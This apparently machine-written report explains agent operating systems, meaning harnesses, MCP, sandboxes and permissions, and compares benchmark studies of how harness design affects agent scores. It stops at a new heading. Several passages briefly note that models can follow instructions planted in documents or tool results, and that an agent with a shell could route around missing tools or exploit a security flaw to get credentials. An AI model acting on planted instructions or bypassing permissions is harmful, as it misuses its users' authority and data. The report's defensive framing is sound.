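# Agent operating systems: the layer between language models and the tools and devices they act through

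## What is an agent operating system?

An agent operating system is system software that manages how AI agents reach language models, memory, tools and devices, much as Windows or Linux manages how ordinary programs reach a computer's processor, files and network. Researchers began proposing such software in 2023. Companies have since used that name or similar ones for quite different kinds of products, and no standard definition exists.

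The case for such a layer starts from the fact that a language model can only take in and produce text. Other software has to move a file or send a message, and that software also determines which files and messages the agent can access. What an agent gets done, and what damage it can do, therefore depends on both the model and this software.

### From language model to agent

A language model is a program that predicts what text comes next after a given text. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang et al., 2026) describes it as a function from a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words) to a probability distribution over the next token. Repeatedly picking a token from that distribution, appending it to the sequence and running the function again produces longer text. The function has no side effects and keeps nothing between calls, so anything meant to influence the output must be in the input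 text.

An agent is a language model running in a loop with software that carries out actions. The programmer Simon Willison had avoided the word for years because everyone meant something different by it. Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, settled on this: "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." (LLM stands for large language model.)

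*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop that runs Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The software sends the model a prompt that contains the user's request and a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the arguments it takes. The model replies with either a message for the user or a tool call, which is structured output that names one of the tools and fills in its arguments. In Bolin's example, the model calls a tool that runs typed commands and gives it the command to print a file called README.md. The software runs the command, adds the file's contents to the end of the prompt and sends the whole prompt back to the model. The loop repeats until a reply contains no tool call, which can take hundreds of rounds. Because every round lengthens the prompt, the software also has to keep it within the context window, the most text the model can handle at once. Codex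 does this by replacing a long history with a shorter stand-in.

Anthropic's *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own." Usually the customer's program runs the tool, but Anthropic's servers run a few tools, such as web search. With a customer's tool, the model receives the tool's description and result, but not the code that produces the result.

This surrounding software is usually called the harness. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) lists many duties for it, including deciding what the model sees, which tools it may call, where to store information, how to recover from failures and when to stop. For example, Anthropic's coding product Claude Code is a harness around the model Claude, according to product documentation cited in *What makes a harness a harness* (2026). The formula "agent = model + harness" became popular only in early 2026, which *Harness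 Engineering* (2026) credits to a series of articles from the software company LangChain. Some authors use a separate term, scaffold, for whatever developers assemble before the model starts running. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) drops the distinction because, in practice, the harness keeps rebuilding those parts while the agent runs.

A harness also needs a way to reach tools that other people have written. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting AI applications with external systems, introduced by Anthropic in 2024, according to the Agentic AI Foundation. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) describes three kinds of component. The host is the application that contains the harness. Servers are separate programs, on the same machine or across the internet, and each offers a few tools, such as tools for working with files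 or a database. Clients are connectors inside the host, one for each server. The host enforces security rules and obtains the user's consent. It keeps the full conversation and is designed to give each server only the information it needs. The Model Context Protocol (2026) project reported close to half a billion downloads a month of its main software kits.

### What an ordinary operating system does

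An operating system shares a machine among programs, controls their access to it and keeps information after they stop.

An operating system shares a computer among processes, which are running programs with their own private memory. A laptop runs hundreds of processes on a handful of processor cores. The kernel, the trusted core of the operating system, gives each process a slice of time in turn. *LLM as OS, Agents as Apps* (Ge, Ren and colleagues, 2023) describes the result as the illusion of having a processor to oneself. The kernel also keeps a separate map of memory for each process, so one process cannot address another's memory.

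An operating system controls access through system calls. A program cannot read the disk directly, so it must issue a system call, which is a request to the kernel to open a file, start another process or send data over the network. Steinder and Franke (2026), in *Towards an Agent Operating System*, call this "the only legal crossing" between programs and the kernel, and the processor's hardware enforces it. The kernel checks each request against stored permissions, which record which user accounts may read or change what. If the request passes, the kernel does the work through a driver, software that translates a general instruction such as "read" into the commands of a particular device. The program therefore doesn't need to know what kind of disk it is reading. Device makers write most drivers, since no kernel team could cover thousands of products.

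A file stores information and has a name, an owner and permissions. It remains after the process that wrote it has ended and the power has gone off.

On a typical desktop computer, these permissions belong to the user's account, so a program the user starts can open almost anything the user can, including tax returns, whether or not its task requires it. A sandbox is an enclosed environment that limits which files, processes and networks a program can reach. Codex runs its commands in a sandbox, with a list of folders they can write to and a rule about network access. Bolin points out that this sandbox covers only the command tool that comes with Codex. Tools from MCP servers have to supply their own protection.

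### One request, from words to effect

Suppose in December 2026 someone types "find last month's invoices and email them to the accountant" into an assistant on a laptop. The assistant's harness is an MCP host, and it connects to two MCP servers on the same laptop, a file program and a mail program.

1. The harness puts together the prompt: its standing instructions, the date, the user's sentence and descriptions of the tools on offer. The developers and the user decided which tools would be on that list when they set the assistant up.

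2. The model turns the prompt into a tool call for an operation named find_files, with a folder and a range of dates as arguments. The model has chosen where to look. Nothing has yet happened on the laptop.

3. The harness checks the call against its rules and decides that a search in this folder needs no approval. Its MCP client then sends the file program a message along these lines:

   ```
   {"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 7, "method": "tools/call",
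    "params": {"name": "find_files",
               "arguments": {"folder": "Documents/Invoices",
                             "from": "2026-11-01",
                             "to": "2026-11-30"}}}
   ```

4. The file program is an ordinary process. It makes system calls to list the folder. The kernel decides whether the user's account may read that folder, and the kernel, through the disk driver, does the reading.

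5. The file program returns four file names, and the harness adds them to the prompt and calls the model again. The model picks out three as invoices and leaves the fourth, a quotation. After another round to look up the accountant's address, it produces a call to send_email with a recipient, a short message and three attachments.

6. The rules of this harness require consent before any email goes out. The harness displays the recipient and the attachments and waits, and the user decides. Under a looser setting the harness would have gone straight ahead.

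7. The mail program reads the attachments and opens a network connection, and the kernel checks both requests. The mail program then presents the user's stored login credential to the mail service. The service decides whether the credential is valid and, if it is, delivers the message. Nothing on the laptop can call it back.

8. The service's confirmation travels through the mail program and the harness into the prompt. The model produces a closing sentence for the user with no tool call in it, and the loop ends.

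Only the model and the consenting user decided whether these were the right invoices and the right accountant. The kernel checked the process's permissions, and the mail service checked that the credential was valid. If the model had picked a customer's address by mistake and the user had clicked through, the kernel and the mail service would still have let the message pass. Sharma and Shah (2026), in *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)*, trace this to the use of the process as the unit of control. A process represents execution and resource use, but not intent or the terms on which someone delegated the work. Much of the argument for a new layer starts from that gap.

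### Capability and authority

An agent's capability is easy to confuse with its authority. Capability is what the agent can accomplish, such as telling an invoice from a quotation or planning a search. Authority is what its tools, connections and permissions let it do, regardless of its skill.

Given the invoice request, a very strong model in a chat window with no tools can suggest where such files usually are and draft a faultless covering note. It cannot look in the folder or send the email. Anthropic uses sending an email as an example of an action that a model can describe but only a tool can perform. The model's text may still persuade a person to do something, but that person then acts on their own authority.

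In the reverse case, a weak model has full access through a command tool and a mail credential, both under the user's account, with no sandbox or approval step. It may attach the entire folder, including payroll, and send it to the first address that contains the word "accounts". The harness executes that call just as it would a sensible one. Li and colleagues report that deployed agents by default run whatever the model outputs with the user's full authority, whether the output follows the user's request or text returned by a tool. A better model would make the mistake less often, but putting the payroll out of reach requires a change to the harness, the operating system or the permissions.

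### Three uses of the term

In research papers, "agent operating system" usually means a new layer between agents and the ordinary operating system. Sharma and Shah define it as systems software that manages the life cycle, execution, coordination and governance of agents while staying deterministic at the boundary where a model's output turns into effects. The model may be unpredictable, but the same rule applied to the same tool call must always give the same verdict. They treat tool calls as the counterpart of system calls and a model's output as a proposal, with enforcement left to execution. Their layer sits above the existing kernel and doesn't replace it, as is also true of the more recent *AgentKernel* (2026). Steinder and Franke require the layer to enforce guarantees that application code cannot provide on its own, so they would not count a library of useful functions as an agent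 operating system.

Li and colleagues, by contrast, argue that a deployed agent already serves as an operating system if it shares the host's resources among concurrent activities, controls access to them through a fixed interface and keeps state from one session to the next. Five widely used agents, including Claude Code and Codex, meet all three criteria, while a chatbot meets none. On this view, agent operating systems already exist but still need the protections that ordinary operating systems have. The disagreement between the two camps is partly about terminology, and both want enforcement that does not depend on the model's good behaviour.

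Operating-system makers use the term, or close variants of it, for an ordinary operating system with agent features. Microsoft has described "agent-like functions built into the operating system" in Windows. In November 2025, its Windows chief, Pavan Davuluri, wrote that Windows was "evolving into an agentic OS". The statement dismayed many customers, as well as PC Gamer, which covered it in *Windows is evolving into an agentic OS says Windows president*. GeekWire reports that Davuluri has since changed how he talks about the plan without abandoning it.

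Companies also use the name to market workplace software. Slack's *What Is an Agentic OS?* (2026) applies it to Slack, the office messaging service, as an "operating layer for AI" that coordinates agents, connects them to company data and keeps people in control. According to the guide, such a product manages agents and their interactions with people, data and tools, while a traditional operating system manages hardware. Slack's access limits and audit trails overlap with what researchers want from a new layer. But Slack is an application, and an agent with a command tool on someone's laptop can act without going through it, whereas programs can reach files only through the kernel. The rest of this report covers new layers beneath agents and ordinary operating systems with agent features, not workplace software that only shares the name.

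### From the "LLM OS" to 2026

Karpathy (2023), an AI researcher known for his work at OpenAI and Tesla, made the best-known version of the comparison in a post on 28 September 2023. He wrote that language models were coming to look less like chatbots and more like "the kernel process of a new Operating System", one that already coordinated text, sound and images, ran programs, browsed the internet and retrieved stored files. He also likened the market for models, with GPT, PaLM, Claude and Llama, to the market for operating systems, with Windows, OS X and Linux. He expanded the idea in a talk, which Willison (2023) summarised that November. In December Ge and colleagues made the comparison more complete, matching the model to the kernel, the context window to memory, external storage to files, tools to devices and programming libraries, and agents to applications. AIOS, a working system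 with a scheduler and a memory manager for agents, followed. By June 2025 Karpathy, in *Software Is Changing (Again)*, was speaking of a "New LLM OS" and comparing the state of the field to computing in about the 1960s. Hugging Face's *What's Software 3.0?* explains that computers were then expensive central machines and users shared time on them.

The model's place in the comparison has changed a good deal since 2023. Karpathy and Ge and colleagues put it in the role of the kernel. This is an awkward fit because everything else has to trust the kernel, and a model can be wrong or can follow instructions that an attacker has planted in a document. Sharma and Shah therefore put the model outside the trusted part of the system. Li and colleagues liken it to the processor. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (Lin, Pao and colleagues, 2026) surveys the debate over whether a model resembles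 a processor or an operating system, and proposes splitting the system into a probabilistic side, where the model computes, and a deterministic side, which controls what it should be computing.

Commercial interest has kept pace. On 7 October 2026 Microsoft held a Windows event in San Francisco, which Nusca (2026) covered for Fortune in *Microsoft revamps Windows for agentic AI*. Agreement on basics has lagged behind. Steinder and Franke compare the present to the years before POSIX, the standard that let one program run on many versions of Unix. An agent written for LangGraph, a popular framework for building agents, does not run on its rival CrewAI, and one framework's auditing tools cannot interpret an authorisation rule written for another.

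## Why does an agent need more than a capable model?

If either an agent's model or its harness is close to useless, the other achieves little, so what the agent gets done is better pictured as a product of the two than as a sum. The formula "agent = model + harness", which the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) also uses, suggests instead that a good enough model could make up for a poor harness. How much each part matters in practice has to be tested, and since 2024 researchers have run a fair number of experiments that keep the model fixed and change what it can see and do.

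### What an agent can see and do

*OS Agents* (Hu, Xiong et al., 2025) surveys agents that operate computers and phones through the interfaces an operating system already provides. An OS agent in this sense is a user of an operating system, not an operating system for agents. The survey describes an agent's situation in three terms. The environment is the platform the agent works in, such as a desktop, a phone or the web. The observation space is the information the agent can get about the system's state and the user's activity, such as screenshots, a text description of the screen or a web page's HTML. The action space is what the agent can do in the environment, including clicking, typing, navigating an interface and calling outside tools.

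In the invoice example, the environment is the laptop with its mail account, and the action space is the list of tools. The observation space contains only four file names and, later, an address and a confirmation. If the files had been called scan_0411.pdf to scan_0414.pdf and the assistant had lacked a tool for opening them, nothing in the prompt would have distinguished the quotation from the invoices. Even a better model could only have guessed or asked the user.

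Hu and colleagues also name three abilities that an agent needs: understanding what it observes, planning a sequence of actions, and grounding, which means turning a plan into an executable action with the right parameters. For example, grounding turns the plan "press Save" into a click at the pixel coordinates of the Save button. The difficulty of grounding depends a good deal on the action space, since a tool that takes a file name needs no coordinates.

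### A rough model of a long task

For one step of a task to succeed, the needed action has to be available, the model has to pick it from what it observes, and the action has to run as intended. Write *a*, *m* and *r* for the chances of these, each given that the earlier conditions hold. The chance of success at that step is then

```
s = a × m × r
```

If a task has *n* independent steps that must all succeed, and each step succeeds with probability *s*, the chance of finishing the task is *s*^*n*.

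An agent with *s* = 0.99 finishes a 50-step task about 61% of the time, while one with *s* = 0.95 finishes about 8% of the time. Few users would notice that four-point difference in *s* on a short task. If *a*, *m* and *r* are each 0.99, *s* is 0.97 and the agent finishes 22% of the time. To finish 90% of the time, it would need *s* of about 0.998.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied much the same model to data from METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do. The data covered 170 tasks, mostly in software and research engineering, and Ord measured their length by the estimated minutes a person would need instead of by steps. A constant chance of failing per minute fitted the agents' results about as well as METR's own curve, which has one more free parameter. On this model, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success,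 so an agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-hour task has a 25% chance of completing a two-hour task. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks are chains of subtasks, where failing any one means failing the whole task, and that the agents of the time recovered poorly from mistakes.

Probably the biggest of this calculation's many omissions is recovery. Suppose *s*, the chance that a step succeeds, is 0.95, but the agent notices four in five of its failed steps and retries each of them once, with the same chance of success. The effective chance per step becomes 0.95 + (0.05 × 0.8 × 0.95) = 0.988, and the chance of finishing 50 steps rises from 8% to 55%. For this to work, the harness has to return an error message that explains the failure, and the model has to respond by doing something different. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (METR, 2025) reviewed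 failed runs and found that newer models adapted to mistakes much better than an older GPT-4, which tended to repeat unsuccessful actions. Agents still struggled where the environment gave no clear feedback. Some steps, such as sending an email, also allow no second try.

Steps also affect one another. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) tested execution alone by giving models the plan and the knowledge they needed. Accuracy per step still fell as the steps accumulated, partly because models made more mistakes once their own earlier mistakes were in the context. Larger models alone did not fix this problem, but letting the model reason before it answered reduced it.

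*a* works more like a ceiling across many tasks than a chance in any single task. If a fifth of the tasks need something the harness does not offer, and there is no workaround, no model can complete more than 80% of them. Retrying a task won't help, because it won't add the missing tool.

Even the constant failure rate is in doubt. Ord abandoned it in 2026, concluding that an agent's risk of failure declines as a task goes on. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that this decline cannot be established from METR's curves either, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve. Suppose half of all tasks have *s* = 0.999 and half have *s* = 0.95. Average success is then 51% at 50 steps and 46% at 100. The second figure is well above the 26% predicted by squaring the first, even though the risk per step never changes within any task. Zhao's reanalysis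 of METR's repeated runs of the same tasks gives some evidence against a declining risk for five frontier models in the older of two data releases, but it rests on assumptions that cannot be checked with the data. The step model helps explain why small differences per step matter, but it is a poor basis for forecasting a particular agent's success.

### Either part can be the bottleneck

The experiment in *GUI vs. CLI* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes it unusually easy to tell whether an agent failed because it lacked a necessary action or because it chose badly. It tested agents on 440 desktop tasks in 18 applications, including the audio editor Audacity and the office suite LibreOffice. One group of agents saw screenshots and could use only a mouse and keyboard. The other could use only a package of ready-made commands for each application, and was not allowed to edit files directly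 or write its own code to get around gaps in the package. Both groups had the same goals, starting states and automatic checks.

GPT-5.4 completed 59.1% of the tasks through the screen and 24.3% through the commands. Claude Opus 4.7 managed 55.9% and 24.3%. The best command-line result, 48.2%, came from the newer GPT-5.5, which still fell short of the older model at the screen. (The harnesses differed as well, so not all of the gap comes from the type of interface.)

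Most of the trouble came from missing commands. The original package could satisfy only 37.6% of the individual checks. Adding the missing commands raised command-line success by 21 points, from 48.2% to 69.3%. The researchers had used the checks to identify what to add, so they treat 69.3% as a diagnostic upper bound rather than a result a user could expect.

Zhou and colleagues examined 80 failed runs of the best agent on each side. At the command line, they traced 93.8% of failures to commands that were missing or did not work as documented. At the screen, the agent could reach all of the applications' ordinary menus and controls. In 61.3% of the failures there, it performed operations in the wrong order, skipped a confirmation or stopped too early. In the rest, it could not find the right control. In the step model, *a* was low at the command line, while the main problem at the screen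 was *m*.

A good tool does not correct a wrong plan. If the assistant's model mistakenly passes October's dates to find_files, the search runs without an error and the accountant gets the wrong month's invoices.

### Purpose-built tools and the plain shell

In 2024 the evidence favoured building special tools for agents. Yang, Jimenez and colleagues argued in *SWE-agent* (2024) that language models are a new kind of end user and need their own interface, much as programmers benefit from code editors. They tested GPT-4 Turbo on the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite, a benchmark that involves fixing bugs in open-source Python projects. In one setting the model worked through a plain shell, the standard Linux program for running typed commands. In the other it also had commands designed for it. A search command returned at most 50 results and prompted the model for a narrower query if there were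 more, a viewer showed 100 lines of a file at a time, and an editor discarded any edit with a syntax error and explained the error.

The model solved 18.0% of the tasks with the special commands and 11.0% with the shell. The paper's headline gain of 10.7 points uses a lower shell score of 7.3%, measured without a worked demonstration in the prompt. The design of the commands also mattered. A search tool that showed matches one at a time, as human editors do, lowered the score to 12.0%, below the 15.7% the agent reached with no special search at all. The model tended to step through every match until it ran out of budget or context. Showing whole files instead of 100 lines lowered the score by 5.3 points.

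Scores for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a 2025 model, still showed this kind of gap. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) lists its score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 human-checked tasks, as 52.8% with a minimal shell-only harness and 63.2% with SWE-agent and its tools. The reported scores come from different sources, so this is not a controlled comparison.

Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled comparison in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*. They built a harness with a fixed main loop and swapped its components. For the tools, they compared a shell alone with a full set that added separate operations for reading, writing, editing and searching files and for fetching web pages. They tested three sizes of Nvidia's Nemotron-3 model and one model from Mistral on SWE-bench Verified and on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which has 89 command-line tasks. The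 table gives success rates, with the mean cost per task in brackets.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified, all tools | SWE-bench Verified, shell only | Terminal-Bench, all tools | Terminal-Bench, shell only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 25.2% ($0.09) | 10.2% ($0.03) | 13.5% ($0.14) | 3.4% ($0.02) |
| Nemotron-3 120B | 44.0% ($0.34) | 42.4% ($0.35) | 28.1% ($0.28) | 23.6% ($0.41) |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 65.8% ($2.33) | 69.4% ($1.11) | 44.9% ($2.43) | 50.6% ($1.70) |
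| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 68.6% ($3.14) | 45.4% ($1.72) | 37.1% ($2.22) | 43.8% ($2.75) |

In the Nemotron family, the smallest model's performance collapses without the special tools, and the middle one's drops a little. The largest does slightly better with the shell, at 30 to 53% lower cost, because it combines several operations into one command. The smallest model failed mainly because it kept calling tools it knew from training that the harness no longer offered, which ended 66% of its shell-only runs on Terminal-Bench.

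*What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) found that swapping one whole harness for another usually changes a model's score by 5 points or less. It cites this study as finding that capable models do as well with only a shell, and at lower cost. That is true of the largest Nemotron but less true of Mistral's model, which had the best score of the four on SWE-bench Verified with all the tools and lost 23 points without them. About a third of its shell-only runs there ended before it had edited any files. On Terminal-Bench it did somewhat better with the shell alone, at a higher cost, but with so few tasks that difference isn't statistically significant. Whether a model can do without special tools therefore seems to depend on the kind of task and on which actions the model has learnt to use, as well as on its general strength. The experiment also changed more than the number of tools,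 since the file tools came with safeguards that the shell lacked, such as a check for errors after each edit.

Fan and colleagues also varied how much of the history stayed in the model's context. With a context window of 32,000 tokens and no method for shortening the history, 79% of runs on SWE-bench Verified overflowed the window. Shortening methods raised success by 36 points on average across the four models. With a 128,000-token window, the gain was under 3 points. The effect of giving the agent a written plan to keep up to date depended on the model. On the same benchmark, the plan raised the smallest model's success by 11.6 points but changed success by 2 points or less for the largest Nemotron and the Mistral model. It did cut costs for those two models by about 30%.

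### Screens and programmatic tools

A shell and file tools suit programming, but much other software was made for people with a screen and a mouse. An agent can use that software either by operating the screen or through a programmatic interface that accepts named operations with arguments. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) describes the choice as a tradeoff between explicit meaning and coverage. A call such as "delete row 14" is precise, and software can check it against a rule, but someone must first build that operation. Through the screen, an agent can use old and proprietary programs without special integration, but it has to work out what the pixels mean. *ClawGUI* (2026) adds that people can watch an agent use a screen and step in, whereas they can't easily follow command-line operations.

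Screen control used to be very unreliable. On the original version of OSWorld, a benchmark of 369 tasks in ordinary desktop software, the best agent completed less than 12.2% of tasks, while people completed 72.4%. By August 2026, Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) listed Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% on a later version of the benchmark, using only the screen.

Jia, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *OSWorld-MCP*, measured what programmatic tools add. They gave agents 158 MCP tools for seven common applications and let the model choose at every step between a tool and a screen action. These are the success rates with a limit of 50 steps per task:

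| Model | Screen only | Screen and tools | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 12.8% | 25.2% | 12.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.3% | 27.2% | 13.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 13.9% | 14.8% | 0.9 |
| Qwen3-VL | 33.8% | 39.1% | 5.3 |
| Seed1.5-VL | 34.0% | 38.4% | 4.4 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 40.1% | 43.3% | 3.2 |

With tools, the models that were already good at operating the screen gained 3 to 5 points. Of the three weak models, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro roughly doubled their scores, while Qwen2.5-VL gained almost nothing and did slightly worse on the tasks for which a helpful tool existed. A plausible explanation is that o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro could plan well but clicked badly, so tools helped by reducing the need to click, whereas Qwen2.5-VL also had trouble choosing the right tool.

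Offering a model more tools can also lower its performance. The harness normally showed the model only the tools for the application in use. When Jia and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro all 158 at once, its success rate under a 15-step limit fell from 20.5% to 15.5%. All these gains call for caution because 72 of the candidate tools started as code that o3 had written to solve the benchmark's own tasks. Reviewers removed those that fitted only a single task, but the remaining set probably suits the benchmark better than an ordinary collection would.

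Newer comparisons of screen and command-line agents disagree, largely because they differ in the tasks they choose and in what each agent can access. In *OpenComputer* (2026), screen agents passed more of the 343 tasks than Claude Code did from the command line, even though the tasks excluded applications that are impractical to operate from a terminal. Claude Code was faster, taking 141 seconds per task, compared with 288 for GPT-5.4 and 622 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 using the screen. *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (2026) reports the opposite ranking on phones, where every command-line agent beat every screen agent and took about half as many steps. But its 45 tasks suited the command line, such as filtering many items by several conditions, and even the best agent scored only 68.9%. Combining the two methods may work better than using either alone. In *CUA-Universe* (2026), adding a command line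 to screen control helped the researchers' own model complete a net 41 more of 244 OSWorld tasks, a gain of about 17 percentage points. Microsoft's research system UFO2 also combines the two.

*Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists* (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2026) comes closest to a like-for-like test of graphical and text interfaces, because both gave access to the same operations. An agent running on Google's Gemini Flash models navigated simulated spaces and marked objects in 3D scans and videos, either by clicking through a graphical program or by calling the program's functions as text. On each of four sets of tasks, the scores were within 4 points of each other, and the graphical interface scored higher on two. Aggarwal and Welleck also cite earlier work in which the gap narrowed from one generation of Claude to the next. So for strong models, the type of interface seems to matter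 less than whether it gives access to the needed operation, though speed and cost can still differ.

### Will better models make the layer unimportant?

Several of these results support the view that models will outgrow the harness. The special search and editing commands that helped GPT-4 Turbo in 2024 would be useless to the largest Nemotron. Screen control, once a curiosity, is now almost routine, so developers don't need to build a separate tool for every application. If the trend continues, a harness might shrink to a shell, a screen and a loop.

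*From Human Interfaces to Agent Interfaces* (2026) also treats today's agent interfaces as transitional, but for a different reason. It argues that software should be redesigned for machines to use directly, so that agents no longer need an adapter to programs designed for people. *A Decade in a Day* (2026) takes a step in that direction by generating new operations for existing software, with separate commands for reading its state and error messages an agent can act on. If this succeeds, much of the present harness will become unnecessary because the applications will do its work.

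The objection is strong for *m*, the chance that the model picks the right action, and for the part of recovery that depends on the model, but much weaker for *a*. Aggarwal and Welleck had to write a program that displayed the view and offered buttons for moving before their agent could navigate a simulated building. Even the simplest screen agent needs software to take screenshots and pass on its clicks, and a machine where someone has logged in.

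Missing access also causes a larger share of failures as models improve. If 20 of 100 tasks need a connection the agent does not have, a model that solves half of the other 80 fails 60 tasks in total, a third of them because of missing access. A model that solves 95% of the 80 fails 24 in total, 20 of them because of missing access.

A strong model with a shell can sometimes make up for a missing tool. If the harness has no mail tool, the model can write a short program that connects to the mail server. That program runs with the shell's permissions, and it still needs the account's password or another valid credential. Unless the model exploits a security flaw, it has to get the credential from someone entitled to give it.

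## How much do results change when only the software around the model changes?

Two papers from 2026 give almost opposite answers. Zhang, Xu and colleagues argue in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* that when models are of similar strength, the harness often influences results on long tasks more than the model does. Liu and Han ran seven models in three popular harnesses and concluded that the harness mostly changes how many tokens a task uses. Both papers keep the model fixed and swap the entire harness, as a user does when moving from one product to another. Other studies of this kind are also divided.

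Much of the disagreement arises because the studies compared different models and harnesses, repeated their runs a different number of times, and set different limits.

### Splitting a score into parts

Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, write the score of a single run as a sum:

```
score = mean + model effect + harness effect + interaction + rerun noise
```

The mean is the average over every run of every combination. A model effect is how far the model's average over all the harnesses lies above or below that mean. A harness effect is the same thing for a harness, averaged over all the models. The interaction is the average for one pair of a model and a harness, minus the sum of the mean and the two effects. It is positive when the pair does better than the separate averages would predict. Rerun noise is the difference between one run and its pair's average. It arises because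 models pick their tokens partly at random, so the same agent can solve a task in one run and fail it in the next.

For example, Liu and Han ran Qwen3.6-35B and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the 45 hardest tasks of SWE-bench Verified, twice in each harness. The table shows how many tasks each run solved with mini-SWE-agent, which offers only a shell, and with OpenCode, which adds tools for reading, editing and searching files and shortens long histories.

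| Model | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B | 15 and 13 | 11 and 11 | 12.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 21 and 20 | 27 and 27 | 23.75 |
| Average | 17.25 | 19 | 18.125 |

The model effects are +5.625 tasks for DeepSeek and −5.625 for Qwen. The harness effects are +0.875 for OpenCode and −0.875 for mini-SWE-agent. If these effects simply added to the overall average of 18.125, DeepSeek in OpenCode would solve 18.125 + 5.625 + 0.875 = 24.625 tasks. It solved 27, so the interaction is +2.375. The same sum for Qwen in OpenCode gives 13.375, but it solved 11, so its interaction is −2.375. Every run was within one task of the average for its model and harness.

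A harness effect of less than one task might suggest that the choice of harness hardly matters. But OpenCode beat mini-SWE-agent by 6.5 tasks with DeepSeek and lost to it by 3 with Qwen, and averaging over the two models hides most of this. (The DeepSeek gap is the largest that Liu and Han found on these tasks. The Qwen gap is small enough to be chance.)

Squaring each part and adding up the squares over all eight runs gives its share of the total variation. Here the model accounts for 82%, the harness for 2%, the interaction for 15% and rerun noise for 1%. With only one run per model-harness pair, the interaction could not be separated from rerun noise, because there would be no second run to show whether a surprising score repeats.

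Wang and colleagues did this on a larger scale, running five open-weight models in five harnesses on 107 medical tasks, three times each. On average, the model accounted for 58% of the variation, the harness for 12%, the interaction between the two for another 12% and rerun noise for 18%. These shares depended heavily on the kind of task. When agents had to find facts in long patient histories, the harness and the interaction together accounted for 40%. On workflows with clinical data, where agents rarely succeeded, rerun noise accounted for 40% and the model for 36%.

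On the patient histories and a set of clinical calculations, the harnesses differed mostly in whether the agent delivered an answer at all. The rate of answering varied between harnesses by up to 54 points, while scores on questions that every harness answered usually differed by only 2 to 6 points. With Qwen3.6, for example, a harness called ZeroClaw ran into the one-hour time limit in 50 of 96 attempts at the calculations, which makes the model look worse at medicine than it is.

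### Experiments with large differences

The most quoted figures in Zhang and colleagues' paper are for Claude Opus 4.5 on SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of long programming tasks. The model solved 45.9% of the tasks in a standard harness called SEAL and 55.4% in Claude Code. That 9.5-point difference is about twice the 4.9-point gap between the best and worst of six leading models in SEAL. The figures come from a leaderboard published by a vendor, Morph, and Zhang and colleagues accept that such public scores can't isolate the cause of a difference.

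They therefore ran their own experiment, with GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1 in three harnesses on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The minimal harness did not shorten the history, retry failed tool calls or check the model's work. The fullest one did all of these, and could also detect loops and return to an earlier state. Moving from the minimal harness to the fullest raised the three models' scores by 8.5 to 13 points, whereas the models in any one harness were 2.5 to 5 points apart. In the decomposition of the scores, averaged over two runs, the harness accounts for 88% of the variation and the model for 3%. The rest comes from the interaction between the two and some leftover noise.

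This result is nearly the reverse of the medical one, but the experiment's design made it likely. Zhang and colleagues chose models that were close together on a coding leaderboard and built harnesses that differed widely. The experiment is good evidence that a bare loop wastes much of what a model can do, but weaker evidence about the choice between two finished products, since most of those have retries.

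Comparisons on Terminal-Bench 2.0 often find large differences too. *How good is your harness?*, a paper at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, statistically separated the harness's effect from the model's and found that picking the best harness gains about as much as picking the best model. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* examined submissions to the benchmark's official leaderboard, which requires five attempts at every task and forbids changes to the time limits. The gaps between harnesses were much larger than most of the reported standard errors, although every harness still needed a strong model. In *HarnessOpt-Bench* (2026), the same model scored from 33% to 61% on a set of Terminal-Bench tasks, depending on which of five off-the-shelf harnesses it ran in.

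Some of these gaps change how the models or harnesses rank. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) lists official Terminal-Bench scores for two models in two harnesses. In Terminus-2, Gemini 3.1 Pro leads Claude Opus 4.6 by 68.5% to 62.9%. In Terminus-Kira, which its developers tuned for Opus, the two score 74.8% and 74.7%. *When Agents Fail* (2026) ran every model-harness pair four times on all 89 tasks. The DeepSeek model had its best average, 45.8%, in the DeepAgents harness. MiniMax-M3 had its worst there, 21.6%, which was 18 points below its average in OpenCode. With four runs per pair, a gap that large is hard to attribute to chance.

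Outside programming, the main evidence for large effects comes from *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of workplace tasks. Its first version, from May, reported a spread of 23.8 points between six harnesses, and later papers still quote that figure. The October revision reports a spread of 6.6 points between seven harnesses, averaged over all ten models and including a small set of multimodal tasks. On the 274 general tasks, which are scored by automatic checks that give partial credit, the best and worst harness were 5.0 to 9.5 points apart for nine of the models. The tenth, Qwen3.8-27B, scored 65.1 in the OpenCode harness and 25.9 in Goose, a gap of 39.2 points.

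Scores that give partial credit can hide differences in how often a model finishes the whole task. GLM-5.3 scored nearly the same in OpenCode (70.3) and Codex (68.6), but its rate of fully completed tasks was 13.5 percentage points higher in OpenCode.

### Experiments with small differences
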